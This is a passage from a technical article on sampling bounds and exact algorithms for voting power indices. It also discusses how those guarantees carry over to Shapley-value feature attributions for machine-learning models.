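Recovering the full order is even harder, because n indices between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 cannot all be far apart. If the smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking is g, the indices in increasing order are at least 0, g, 2g, and so on, so their sum is at least g · n(n − 1)/2. Since the sum is 1, g is at most 2/(n(n − 1)). Even in the most favourable game, the gap formula then requires n²(n − 1)² ln(2n/δ)/2 orderings.

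| Voters | One index within 0.01 | All indices within 0.01 | Total variation within 0.01 | Full order, evenly spaced indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,400 | 30,000 | 49,600 | 24,300 |
| 51 | 18,400 | 38,100 | 191,700 | 24.8 million |
| 1,000 | 18,400 | 53,000 | 3.5 million | 5.3 trillion |

All the counts use δ = 0.05. The last column is the smallest number the gap formula can give for a committee of that size. Real committees' values are less evenly spaced, so the formula gives them larger numbers. For a ranking of 1,000 players, the third column is off by a factor of about 100 million.

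### How cautious the bound is in practice

Bachrach and colleagues tested their counts on simulated weighted voting games with 10 to 13 voters. They drew the weights either uniformly between 1 and 20 or from a normal distribution with mean 10 and a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. The quota was a random value between a quarter and three quarters of the total weight. The games were small enough that they could compute the exact indices for comparison, although the exact Shapley–Shubik indices for 13 voters took about an hour on a standard PC of the time. They set ε and δ to 0.025 or 0.05 and ran the sampling algorithm 10,000 times on each game.

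The estimates were far more accurate than required. In a game with 10 voters and ε = δ = 0.025, the formula for one voter gives 3,506 orderings. The Shapley–Shubik estimates had an average error of 0.004, and about one in 100,000 missed by more than 0.025, compared with the one in 40 allowed by the bound.

Bachrach and colleagues then reduced the number of orderings to find how few were enough. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the games they report needed between 19% and 25% of the prescribed number. In one game with 12 voters and ε = δ = 0.05, they used 19% of the prescribed 738 orderings, or about 138, and 4.1% of the estimates were off by more than 0.05. The Banzhaf value needed between 25% and 44% of the prescribed number.

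These failure rates are averages over voters. With 12 voters, a rate of 4.1% means about one estimate outside the tolerance every two runs, so 138 orderings would not keep all 12 estimates within the tolerance in 95% of runs. The simulations support using fewer orderings for a single index, but a ranking still needs the adjustment for the number of voters.

Fewer orderings than Hoeffding's inequality prescribes are enough, largely because the variance is small. A yes/no trial with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so its count must cover that worst case. With 12 voters the average index is 1/12, and the variance at that value is 0.076, less than a third of the maximum. Even at p = 1/2, Hoeffding's count is about twice what the normal approximation gives. Together, these two effects imply that about 16%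 of the prescribed orderings should be enough for a voter with an index of 1/12 at δ = 0.05, and 18% at δ = 0.025. Voters with larger indices need more. These predictions agree well with the simulations.

Variance also explains why the Banzhaf value needed more samples, and it is a simpler explanation than Bachrach and colleagues' suggestion that the Shapley–Shubik index might be less sensitive to changes in the weights. Banzhaf values need not add up to 1. If 12 voters have equal weights and a coalition needs six of them to win, each voter's Shapley–Shubik index is 0.083 and each Banzhaf value is 0.226, so the Banzhaf samples have more than twice the variance.

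A user who knows an upper limit on the indices can put the variance into the guarantee. Bernstein's inequality, an older relative of Hoeffding's, gives

M ≥ (2σ² + 2ε/3) · ln(2n/δ) / ε²

where σ² is the largest variance of any voter's trials. In the Electoral College of the 1990s the largest state had an index of 10.8%, so σ² was 0.096. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the count falls from 38,100 to about 15,200. The effect is much larger when n is large and all the indices are small. For 1,000 voters who all have indices close to 0.001, estimating each to within half the average takes about 99,000 orderings by this formula, compared with 21 million by Hoeffding's.

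The gap formula is safe for every game, but for players with small indices it can give several hundred times more orderings than a ranking needs. In that same Electoral College, a fourth electoral vote added about 0.0018 to the index of a three-vote state. For a gap of that size, the formula gives 4.7 million orderings to tell a three-vote state from a four-vote state. But the two states are rarely the pivot, so the difference between their contributions is nearly always zero and has a small variance. By the normal approximation, the chance of putting one such pair in the wrong order falls to 5% after about 10,500 orderings.

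### Could another method need fewer?

Bachrach and colleagues also proved limits on what any method can achieve for the Banzhaf value, which they chose because it made the analysis easier. They treated v as a black box, so a method can check whether a coalition wins but has no other information about the game.

They show that any deterministic method, meaning one that uses no randomness, needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n evaluations to get its error below c/√n, for some constant c. For example, suppose a game has 21 voters and we want to measure the power of the 21st. A coalition of the other 20 loses if it has fewer than ten members and wins if it has more, whether or not the 21st voter joins. A coalition of exactly ten loses on its own, and the 21st voter turns half of these coalitions into winners. There are 184,756 coalitions of ten, so this voter has a Banzhaf value of 92,378/2²⁰, or 0.088.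 Because a deterministic method's tests are predictable, an opponent can arrange the game so that the first 92,378 coalitions of ten it tests with the 21st voter added all lose. Until then the method cannot distinguish this voter from one with no power. Random sampling estimates the same value to within 0.04, with 95% confidence, from 1,153 coalitions.

The limit for randomized methods applies only to extreme accuracy. Bachrach and colleagues proved that no randomized method with a constant failure probability below 1/2 can reach an accuracy of 1/q(n) in polynomial time, where q(n) grows faster than any polynomial in n but stays below 2ⁿ. The proof picks a few coalitions of half the other voters at random and makes the voter under study decisive only in those. A method with too few evaluations will probably miss them all and so cannot detect that the voter has any power. The result counts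 evaluations, not computing time, so it does not depend on whether P equals NP. It also doesn't apply to games with a known compact description, so it does not contradict the exact method for the Electoral College, which works directly with the states' weights.

Neither theorem shows that the factor 1/ε² in the sampling bound is necessary. Arguments based on a few hidden decisive coalitions give a lower bound closer to 1/ε. For example, *Data Banzhaf* (2022) shows that any method that estimates all Banzhaf values to within ε needs at least (1 − 2δ)/(2ε) evaluations. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is 45 evaluations, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 18,445 samples as sufficient for a single voter.

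An older result on estimating averages closes most of this distance. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, studied methods that estimate the average of an unknown yes/no function by looking up its value at chosen points. They proved that, when the function has enough points, every such method needs at least

(1/(4ε²)) · ln(1/(8e√π · δ))

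lookups, even if it picks each point in the light of earlier answers. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 this is about 8,100, while Hoeffding's count is about 38,000. The two formulas differ by a constant factor, so in the worst case 1/ε² is the right rate.

Their theorem also applies to the Banzhaf value. For any yes/no function f on the coalitions of the other voters, we can define a game in which every coalition without voter i loses, and a coalition S together with voter i wins exactly when f(S) is yes. The Banzhaf value of voter i is then the average of f. The same construction works for the Shapley value if n is large compared with 1/ε, because then no small group of coalitions has much weight in the average.

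The 1/ε and 1/ε² bounds come from different games. The 1/ε² bound, from Canetti and colleagues, uses a voter who is decisive in slightly more or slightly less than half of all coalitions, where the variance is at its maximum. The 1/ε bound uses a voter with a few hidden decisive coalitions and a value of about ε. The variance there is also about ε, so the count σ²/ε² falls to 1/ε. Plain sampling therefore works at close to the best possible rate in both cases, provided the user sets M from the variance and not from the range alone.

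## Cutting the number when the voters' order is known

In every weighted voting game, a voter with more votes never has a smaller Shapley–Shubik index than a voter with fewer, so any estimate that ranks the one with fewer votes higher is wrong. Plain sampling does not use this fact.

Matsui and Matsui described a way to use the known order after sampling. It finds the most likely set of indices that never rise as the weights fall, by averaging neighbouring estimates that are in the wrong order. In the four-voter game (quota 50; 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes), three sampled orderings gave estimates of 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/3. Voters 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, so each gets their average, 1/6. This adjustment takes almost no computation but introduces a bias. Voters 2 and 3 have equal indices, yet the method averages their estimates only when voter 3 is ahead by chance, so over many runs voter 2's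 average estimate is higher.

Ushioda and colleagues use the order during the sampling instead. Their algorithm stays unbiased and always gives voters with equal indices equal estimates.

### How orderings form chains

Number the voters from heaviest to lightest. Take an ordering whose pivot is voter i, and swap the places of voter i and the next heavier voter, i − 1. Voter i − 1 is then the pivot of the new ordering. There are two cases to check:

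- If i − 1 originally arrived after i, the voters ahead of the pivot's place are the same as before, and they still lose. Voter i − 1 now joins them with at least as many votes as i had, so the total reaches the quota.
- If i − 1 originally arrived before i, the group ahead of the pivot's place now contains i instead of i − 1. It is no heavier than before, so it still loses. When i − 1 arrives, the group has the same members as it had after the old pivot arrived, so it wins.

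Repeating the swap moves the pivot up the list until it reaches voter 1. Each swap can be undone, so no two orderings lead to the same one, and every ordering belongs to exactly one chain. If the lightest pivot in a chain is voter L, the chain has L orderings, one for each pivot from voter 1 to voter L.

In the four-voter game, one chain starts with the ordering 1, 4, 2, 3, where voter 4 is the pivot. Swapping 4 and 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 4, with voter 3 as the pivot. The next swaps give 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 2, 1, 3, 4, where the pivots are voters 2 and 1. The 24 orderings divide into ten chains:

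| Lightest pivot, L | Chains | Orderings | Chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1/6 |

Voters 2 and 3 are the pivot equally often, so every ordering with voter 2 as the pivot comes from one with voter 3 as the pivot, and no chain starts at voter 2.

### The algorithm

Plain sampling gives the pivot of each sampled ordering a score of 1. Ushioda and colleagues share that score equally among all the pivots in the chain:

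1. Draw an ordering at random and find its pivot.
2. Swap the pivot with the next lighter voter. If that voter is the pivot of the new ordering, continue from there. Otherwise undo the swap and stop. The last pivot found is voter L.
3. Add 1/L to the scores of voters 1 to L.
4. After M orderings, divide every score by M.

Step 2 needs little arithmetic. Suppose the pivot i has wᵢ votes, the next lighter voter j has wⱼ, and the voters ahead of i have s in total. If j arrives after i, j is the new pivot when s + wⱼ reaches the quota. If j arrives before i, j is the new pivot when s − wⱼ + wᵢ is below the quota.

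In the ordering 3, 2, 4, 1, voter 2 is the pivot and s is 20. Voter 3 arrives earlier, and 20 − 20 + 30 = 30 is below 50, so the swap succeeds and s becomes 30. Voter 4 arrives later, and 30 + 10 = 40 is also below 50, so the search stops with L = 3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each receive 1/3.

The other two sampled orderings, (1, 4, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 1, 2), have L = 4 and L = 3. After three orderings, the estimates are 11/36 for each of voters 1, 2 and 3, and 1/12 for voter 4. The true indices are 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12. Voter 1's estimate still equals those of voters 2 and 3 because it exceeds them only when the sample includes an ordering with L = 1.

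### Why it is unbiased and less variable

Let C(ℓ) be the number of chains whose lightest pivot is voter ℓ. Such chains contain ℓ · C(ℓ) orderings, so the chance of drawing one is ℓ · C(ℓ)/n!, and the draw earns voter i a credit of 1/ℓ if i ≤ ℓ. The two factors of ℓ cancel, and voter i's expected credit is

Σ_{ℓ ≥ i} C(ℓ)/n!

Voter i is the pivot exactly once in each of these chains and in no others, so this sum is φᵢ, the share of orderings in which i is the pivot. For voter 1 in the four-voter game, the sum is 1/3 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/6 · 1 = 5/12.

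The credit is also the average of plain sampling's 0-or-1 scores over the chain. Averaging within groups can only reduce variance, because it removes the variation inside each group and leaves the variation between groups.

| Voter | Variance per ordering, plain | Variance per ordering, chains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35/144 | 10/144 | 3.5-fold |
| 2 and 3 | 27/144 | 2/144 | 13.5-fold |
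| 4 | 11/144 | 2/144 | 5.5-fold |

For a given accuracy, the number of orderings falls by the same factors. In any weighted voting game, the number for voter i falls by a factor of at least i, which guarantees a reduction for every voter except voter 1. Voter i's credit never exceeds 1/i, so its expected square is at most φᵢ/i and its variance is at most φᵢ(1/i − φᵢ). The variance under plain sampling is φᵢ(1 − φᵢ), which is at least i times as large.

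### How the bounds change

Voter i's credit lies between 0 and 1/i, so the range in Hoeffding's inequality is 1/i instead of 1, and the number of orderings for a single voter becomes

M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²i²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, voter 1 needs 18,445 orderings, voter 2 needs 4,612, voter 10 needs 185 and voter 51 needs 8. The sampling for voter 51 is unnecessary, though, because the 51st largest index cannot exceed 1/51, so a guess of 0.01 is already within the tolerance. A fairer comparison uses a tolerance of one tenth of 1/i, the largest index voter i could have. With that tolerance, 185 orderings are enough for any single voter.

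In the union bound for all voters at once, plain sampling gives every voter the same term. With chains, if voter 1's term is 2x, voter 2's is 2x⁴ and voter 3's is 2x⁹, so the sum barely depends on how many voters follow. *Monte Carlo Methods for the Shapley–Shubik Power Index* covers all the later terms with one small constant:

M ≥ ln(2 · 1.129/δ) / (2ε²)

This gives about 19,050 orderings for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for a committee of any size. Plain sampling needs 38,104 for 51 voters and about 53,000 for 1,000. The constant is larger than necessary, since at δ = 0.05 the later terms add less than one part in 60,000 to the failure probability.

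The guaranteed saving is modest because voter 1's credit can still be as large as 1. The saving is larger when the heaviest voters have equal weights. In the version of the EU Council that Ushioda and colleagues tested, the four largest countries had 29 votes each. Because these weights are equal, the lightest pivot in a chain can't be one of the first three voters, so no credit exceeds 1/4. The same argument gives about 1,160 orderings for all 27 members, compared with 34,924 from the plain bound.

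Equal weights also reduce the number of orderings needed to bound the total variation distance, which matters when errors add up. With chains, L can only be the last voter in a group of equal weight, so the number of different weights replaces n in the plain bound. At the same ε and δ, the EU game, which has nine different weights, needs about 46,200 orderings instead of 108,600. An American Electoral College with 51 voters and 19 different weights needs about 80,800 instead of 191,700. Counting different indices instead of different weights would tighten the bound further, but finding out which indices are equal is NP-complete.

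### Tests on the EU Council and the Electoral College

Ushioda and colleagues compared the two methods on the same two games, with quotas of 255 and 270. They ran each method 100 times at each of 24 sample sizes, from 100,000 to 2.4 million orderings. They used the average errors to estimate how many times more orderings plain sampling needs for the same accuracy.

They also timed both algorithms on games with 10 to 100 voters and random weights. Each ordering took about five times as long as in plain sampling because of the extra work of finding L, so dividing the saving in orderings by five gives a rough saving in time.

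| Game | Voter | Votes | Saving in orderings | Approximate saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Council | 1 | 29 | 25-fold | 5-fold |
| EU Council | 13 | 12 | 48-fold | 10-fold |
| EU Council | 27 | 3 | 35-fold | 7-fold |
| Electoral College | 1 | 45 | 2.7-fold | none (about twice as slow) |
| Electoral College | 26 | 8 | 69-fold | 14-fold |
| Electoral College | 51 | 3 | 65-fold | 13-fold |

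The largest American state gains least because few states have nearly as many votes. The three largest had 45, 41 and 27. Chains with L = 1 or L = 2 therefore occur often enough to matter, and they give the largest state credits of 1 or 1/2, while most other draws give it much less. These occasional large credits account for most of its remaining variance. In the EU game, the four-way tie for the largest weight rules out such large credits.

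The results for the lightest voters agree with theory. Voter n receives a credit only when L = n, so the variance falls by a factor of exactly n(1 − φₙ)/(1 − nφₙ). For the smallest EU member, whose index is about 0.008, the formula gives 34 and the test gave 35. For the smallest American states, whose index is about 0.0054, the formula gives 70 and the test gave 65.

The fivefold increase in running time was measured with one Python program, and a faster implementation could change it. It also depends on how long v takes to evaluate. In a weighted voting game the test in step 2 is a single comparison, but if v were slow to evaluate, every attempted swap would require another slow evaluation.

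### The weights supply the ranking

Every draw in this algorithm credits voters 1 to L equally and the rest not at all, so its estimates never put a lighter voter above a heavier one, whatever the sample size. Because this order is built into the algorithm, seeing it in the estimates isn't evidence that the ranking is correct. The algorithm improves the values, but a user who only wants to rank the voters can sort them by weight without drawing any orderings.

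If the list is in the wrong order, the algorithm gives wrong answers that drawing more orderings does not correct. Suppose a committee has a quota of 2 and two members, A with 2 votes and B with 1. A is the pivot in both orderings, so A's index is 1 and B's is 0. If a user mistakenly lists B first, the pivot is always the second voter on the list, so L is always 2 and both members receive 1/2.

The algorithm needs the players' order but not necessarily their weights. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) ranks player i at least as high as player j if v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither. This rule ranks all the players in every weighted voting game, and the swapping argument works for any win-or-lose game where it does. For a model, one would first have to show that such an order exists.

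Sampling can still show which differences in weight give voters different indices. The gap between the indices of voters i and i + 1 is the chance of drawing L = i, divided by i. If the two indices are equal, L = i never occurs, so a single ordering with L = i proves that voter i has a strictly larger index. In the four-voter game, the chance that voters 1 and 2 are still tied after 25 orderings is (5/6)²⁵, or about 1%. Plain sampling with 25 orderings puts voter 2 ahead in about 12% of runs and ties them in another 6%.

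The reduction is larger for voters with few votes. In the Electoral College of the 1990s, 43 states had at least four votes and eight had three, and the Shapley values of a four-vote state and a three-vote state differed by 0.0018. The chance of drawing L = 43 is 43 times this gap, or about 8%, so 37 orderings are enough to prove the difference with 95% probability. Plain sampling needs about 10,500 orderings to put one such pair in the right order with the same probability.

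If L = i has occurred, the voters are not tied. If it has not, they may be tied, or their gap may be too small to have shown up yet. For some weights, that gap is extremely small.

### When sampling is unnecessary

If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can find every index exactly by counting coalitions. Let c(x, s) be the number of coalitions with s members and a total weight of x. The program starts with the empty coalition, c(0, 0) = 1, and processes the voters one at a time. A voter of weight w can join every coalition counted so far, so the program adds c(x − w, s − 1) to c(x, s), working from large x to small so that no voter joins the same coalition twice.

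To find voter i's index, the program counts coalitions of the other voters. Voter i turns a coalition into a winner if the coalition's weight is from q − wᵢ to q − 1, and each such coalition with s members accounts for s!(n − s − 1)! orderings. In the four-voter game, dividing all the numbers by ten gives a quota of 5 and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Five coalitions of the voters other than voter 1 weigh between 1 and 4, three with one member and two with two members. Each accounts for two of the 24 orderings, so voter 1's index is 10/24 = 5/12.

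The table has about nq entries, and each voter updates them all, so one index takes on the order of n²q steps. Repeating this for every voter would take n³q steps. Uno's *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (2003) reduces the total to n²q by building tables from both ends of the list of voters and combining them, which takes about as long as finding three indices separately. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so its table needs no column for size, and all n values take only nq steps.

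Kurz applied a refined version to the International Monetary Fund, which then had 188 members and required 85% of the votes for important decisions. Far fewer vote totals are possible above such a quota than below it, so counting down from the full membership reduced the work by a factor of about 5.7. Computing all the Shapley–Shubik indices took less than seven minutes on a laptop processor, and computing all the Banzhaf values took less than three seconds.

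The exact results also determined the ranking, including the ties. France and the United Kingdom had the same number of votes and therefore the same index. Every other pair of members had different indices, although some agreed to five decimal places. The plain-sampling formula gives at least 180 billion orderings for a gap below 0.00001 among 188 voters.

Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, further reduced the time to compute all Shapley–Shubik indices, to the order of nq log q. They treat the table as the coefficients of a polynomial and use the fast Fourier transform to multiply polynomials quickly. For the Electoral College, this replaces a factor of 51 with one of about 8, not counting the extra work in each step.

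These methods apply to both games in the sampling tests. For the Electoral College, Uno's method takes roughly two million steps, while even the smallest sample in the tests, 100,000 orderings of 51 voters, involves 5.1 million arrivals.

Sampling becomes useful when the weights are large. Kurz estimated that computing the Shapley–Shubik indices exactly would take four days for a fund with 1,000 members and proportionally more votes. For a company with 1,000 shareholders and a quota of 500 million shares, n²q is 5 × 10¹⁴. The chain algorithm needs only 19,050 orderings to estimate every shareholder's index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The same sample is more precise for smaller shareholders, giving the 500th largest index to within 0.00002 with the same confidence.

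## Which guarantees hold when the value function is a model

Feature scores and voting power come from the same sampling method, but some of the voting formulas can't be reused for feature scores because they depend on properties that a model's output doesn't have.

| In a voting game | When v is a model's output | Effect on the guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Orderings are independent draws | Still true | Estimates stay unbiased, and the union bound still works |
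| Every contribution is 0 or 1 | Contributions can be negative and may have no known limit | The count grows with the square of the range |
| Each ordering has one pivot | Every feature can change the output | The total variation bound fails |
| A small index means a small variance | A value of zero can have a large variance | The saving from Bernstein's inequality needs extra knowledge |
| The players have a known order | They usually have none | The chain algorithm has nothing to work with |
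| No black-box method beats 1/ε² in the worst case | Still true | Only knowledge of the model can improve on it |

### From votes to model outputs

The orderings are independent draws whatever the value function v is, so the estimates stay unbiased as long as v always returns the same value for the same coalition. A trained model usually does this, but a training run may not.

Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of a player's marginal contribution, which is different when the value function is a model. Bachrach and colleagues noted that their method extends to Shapley values in general if the inequality uses the right limits, which they gave as 0 and the largest value of any coalition. Those limits are correct only if adding a player never lowers v, but adding a feature often lowers a prediction. If the model outputs a probability, a contribution can lie anywhere between −1 and 1,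 so the range is 2.

Even in a simple model, a feature's contribution can be either −1 or +1, depending on the ordering. Suppose the model outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, the input to explain is (1, 1), and unknown features are set to 0. The empty and full coalitions are both worth 0, and each feature alone is worth 1. Whichever feature arrives first contributes +1, and the other contributes −1. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, but each feature's contribution has a variance of 1 across orderings, four times the maximum for a voter.

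Many explanations use an output with no upper or lower limit. Sarpong and Commey define a classifier's output as its logit, the raw score before the model converts it to a probability. With two classes, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.999 to 6.9 and 0.999999 to 13.8. Without a limit on the logits, Hoeffding's inequality can't be used to calculate how many orderings are needed.

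Maleki and colleagues give finite-sample bounds for one player in any game, depending on what the user knows. If the contributions have a range of at most r, Hoeffding's inequality gives

M ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If their variance is at most σ², Chebyshev's inequality gives

M ≥ σ² / (δε²)

The second bound doesn't use the range, so it works for logits. But it grows with 1/δ instead of ln(2/δ), so it requires many more orderings when the union bound divides δ among many features. With δ = 0.05 split evenly among 20 features, 1/δ becomes 400 and ln(2/δ) becomes 6.7. Maleki and colleagues also derive a bound for players whose value is small compared with the range, but its constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate the number of orderings.

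Either way, the user has to know r or σ, and sample estimates of both can be misleading. Suppose a feature contributes 10 in one ordering out of 1,000 and nothing in the others, so its Shapley value is 0.01. A sample of 300 orderings misses the large contribution about 74% of the time, and the observed range and variance are then both zero.

In voting games, a small index guarantees a small variance, which is why Bernstein's inequality so greatly reduced the number of orderings needed for committees with many small voters. The two-input model shows that this guarantee fails when contributions can be negative, so a feature near the bottom of the ranking can have the noisiest estimate.

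The bound on total variation distance relies on the one-pivot property, which ensures that any group's combined contribution to one ordering is 0 or 1. A model can lack this property. For example, suppose a model has 20 binary features and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If every input is 1 and every stand-in is 0, each arrival changes the output, alternately by +1 and −1, so a group of ten features can contribute as little as −10 or as much as 10 in one ordering. After 1,000 orderings, half the sum of the absolute errors averages about 0.25, compared with at most 0.07 in a voting game with 20 voters.

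Keeping each estimate within 2ε/n still bounds this sum, but it takes n² ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²) orderings when the model outputs a probability. For 20 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 13.4 million orderings, compared with 84,300 for a voting game. Canonne's argument, which removed the logarithm of n from the all-voter bound, also fails, because it records a single pivot per ordering. The features' values can have opposite signs and add up to zero, as they do here, so they may not be interpretable as shares of a total.

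The chain algorithm of Ushioda and colleagues needs a list of players in which each player is at least as useful as those below it in every coalition. A feature that helps in one coalition may hurt in another, and checking every coalition would take as much computation as calculating the values exactly. Logistic regression with one fixed reference input is an exception. Knowing feature i adds wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to the logit, where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its value and x′ᵢ its reference value. The probability rises with the logit, so a feature with a larger term is more useful in every coalition. Sorting the features by these terms gives the exact Shapley ranking of the probability without any sampling. With several reference inputs, a feature's term differs from one reference to the next, and the argument no longer works.

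The lower bounds for win-or-lose games carry over to models, because a classifier with yes/no inputs and outputs can reproduce any such game, and a method that works for every value function has to work for these too. The lower bound rises when contributions can be negative. For any yes/no function f, we can define a game in which a coalition S without player i is worth 1 − f(S), and S together with i is worth f(S). Player i's contributions are then 1 or −1, and estimating their average to within ε requires estimating the average of f to within ε/2. The lower bound of Canetti and colleagues therefore quadruples for the Banzhaf value, from about 8,100 evaluations to about 32,600 at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Hoeffding's count also quadruples, so its factor r² reflects a real need for more evaluations.

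These limits apply to methods that can only query v. Someone who can look inside the model may do much better.

### Twenty features and a gap of 0.01

Suppose a model outputs a probability and has 20 features, and a user wants to separate two features whose Shapley values differ by 0.01, with a failure probability of 0.05. The tolerance is half the gap, 0.005. For all features at once, Hoeffding's inequality gives

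M ≥ r² · ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

With r = 2 this is about 535,000 orderings. The voting formula, which has r = 1, gives 134,000, too few for the guarantee to hold. Each ordering takes 21 evaluations, so the total for 535,000 orderings is about 11 million, or about 10 million if the user evaluates the empty and full coalitions only once.

Twenty features have only 1,048,576 coalitions, so computing the Shapley values exactly would take about a tenth of the evaluations that the sampling guarantee requires. Even the voting formula would require more evaluations than exact computation. For this gap and failure probability, Hoeffding's count is smaller than the exact count only with 24 or more features.

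Knowing the variance changes the picture. With a range of r, Bernstein's inequality is

M ≥ (2σ² + 2rε/3) · ln(2n/δ) / ε²

If no feature's contributions have a standard deviation above 0.05, this gives about 3,100 orderings.

| What the user knows | Bound | Orderings | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions are 0 or 1, as in voting | Hoeffding, r = 1 | 134,000 | 2.5 million |
| Contributions lie between −1 and 1 | Hoeffding, r = 2 | 535,000 | 10.2 million |
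| Standard deviation at most 0.05 | Chebyshev | 40,000 | 760,000 |
| Standard deviation at most 0.05, and r = 2 | Bernstein | 3,100 | 59,000 |
| Nothing | None (all coalitions) | – | 1.05 million |

More than half of the Bernstein count comes from the range term, which allows for rare large contributions. By the normal approximation, about 270 orderings would put this one pair in the right order 95% of the time, even if the two features' contributions were perfectly negatively correlated. The guarantee needs 3,100 because it covers all 20 features and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The standard deviation of 0.05 is usually estimated from a pilot run, so it has sampling error too.

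Each evaluation of v may also take many model runs, because v is often an average over rows of data that supply the stand-in values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining 9,000 predictions with 1,024 coalitions and 100 rows took about 24 hours on one GPU. That is roughly 920 million model runs. At that speed, with 100 rows per evaluation, one explanation in the 20-feature example would take about 26 hours with Hoeffding's count, nine minutes with Bernstein's, and under three hours if computed exactly.

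### When the form of the model is known

A limit on how fast a model's output changes can supply the missing range. Suppose the output changes by at most L when feature i changes by one unit and everything else stays fixed. If the stand-ins come from a single reference input, adding feature i to a coalition only moves that feature from its reference value to its actual value, so the size of the contribution is at most L times the distance between the two. The bound holds for logits as well as probabilities. For example, if the output changes by at most 0.4 per standard deviation of a feature and the actual value is half a standard deviation from the reference, every contribution lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The range is then 0.4 instead of 2, which reduces Hoeffding's count 25-fold. For a deep neural network, however, the provable values of L are often so large that the bound is useless.

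*LandscapeSHAP* (Milićević, 2026) presents a case in which the range doesn't grow with the number of players. The method explains models that classify shapes by their holes. A preprocessing step records the scales at which each hole in a cloud of points appears and disappears, and turns each hole into a tent-shaped curve. At each scale, the model's inputs are the heights of the tents, sorted from highest to lowest. The players are the holes, and a coalition's value is the model's output when only its holes are present.

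Adding a hole inserts one number into each sorted list. If the heights at some scale are 5, 3 and 1 and the new tent has height 4, the list 5, 3, 1, 0 becomes 5, 4, 3, 1. The entries change by 0, 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, the height of the new tent. Milićević proves that the changes never add up to more than this, no matter which other holes are present. If the output changes by at most L times the total change in the inputs, then every contribution of hole i lies between −Rᵢ and Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is L times the sum of the heights of its tent. The number of orderings for one hole is

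M ≥ 2Rᵢ² · ln(2/δ) / ε²

The user can compute this before drawing any orderings. A linear model on these inputs needs no sampling because its Shapley values have a closed formula.

Milićević used that formula to check the sampling method on five shapes with more than 250 holes each. As the number of orderings M rose from 10 to 3,000, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√M. The correlation between the estimated and exact values levelled off sooner than the error. This is encouraging for rankings, but ordinary correlation mostly reflects the few largest values. Milićević then used 3,000 orderings for a nonlinear classifier because that number had been enough for the linear one. That is a reasonable starting point, but a nonlinear model's contributions can vary more.

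For decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time. To see why this is possible, consider a single leaf and one reference input, which supplies the values of features outside the coalition. A feature is required if it passes every test on the path to the leaf with its actual value but not with its reference value, and blocking if it passes with its reference value but not with its actual value. Let a be the number of required features and b the number of blocking ones. A coalition reaches the leaf only if it contains all the required features and none of the blocking ones.

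A required feature completes the path if it arrives after the other required features and before every blocking feature. If a is the number of required features and b the number of blocking features, this happens in a fraction (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)! of all orderings, and the feature's Shapley value in this leaf's game is that fraction of the leaf's output. A blocking feature's Shapley value is −a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)! times the output. Suppose a leaf adds 0.6 to the score for high income and low debt, and the applicant has both but the reference has neither. Then a = 2 and b = 0, and each feature gets 0.3. Summing each feature's values over the leaves of all the trees gives its exact Shapley value, since the Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of the Shapley values.

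Exact values also make trees useful for testing sampling methods. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) uses TreeSHAP to compute the true values for data sets with too many features to enumerate every subset.

Some value functions have structure even if the model does not. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) studies a version in which v(S) is the expected outcome if someone sets the features in S to their actual values, according to a known graph of causes and effects. Many coalitions then have the same value. If 20 features form a chain in which each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, a coalition's value depends only on its feature nearest the outcome. The roughly one million coalitions then fall into 21 classes, so 21 evaluations give the exact Shapley values. The method's estimates become exact whenever the evaluation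 budget covers all the classes. The method needs a correct causal graph, which is a strong requirement outside well-studied systems.

### What fills in for an unknown feature

The value function includes a method for filling in unknown features, and two common methods can give different rankings. Marginal imputation uses values from other rows of data, regardless of the known features. Conditional imputation uses values that are plausible given the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree in general only if the features are independent.

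Suppose a credit model adds an applicant's monthly income to 0.6 times their savings, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The data also contains annual income, which carries the same information as monthly income, but the model doesn't use it. Savings are independent of income, and the applicant is one standard deviation above average on all three features.

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional |
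|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Annual income | 0 | 0.5 |
| Savings | 0.6 | 0.6 |

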